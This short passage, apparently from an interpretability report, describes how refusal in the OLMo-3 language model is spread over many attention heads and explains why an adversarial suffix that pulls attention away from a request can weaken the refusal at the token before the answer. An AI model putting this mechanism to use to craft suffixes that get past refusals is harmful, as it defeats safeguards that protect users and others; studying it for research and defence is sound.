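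In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal signal came from many attention heads. The ten most important accounted for 45% of the heads' specific contribution, and it took 67 to reach 80%. None of the ten carried mainly harm or moral content. Disabling any one of these heads would do little to help an adversarial input, but a suffix that draws attention away from the request can affect many of them at once. The refusal signal can therefore be easy to attack at the token before the answer, where the heads' contributions combine, even though no single component produces it.
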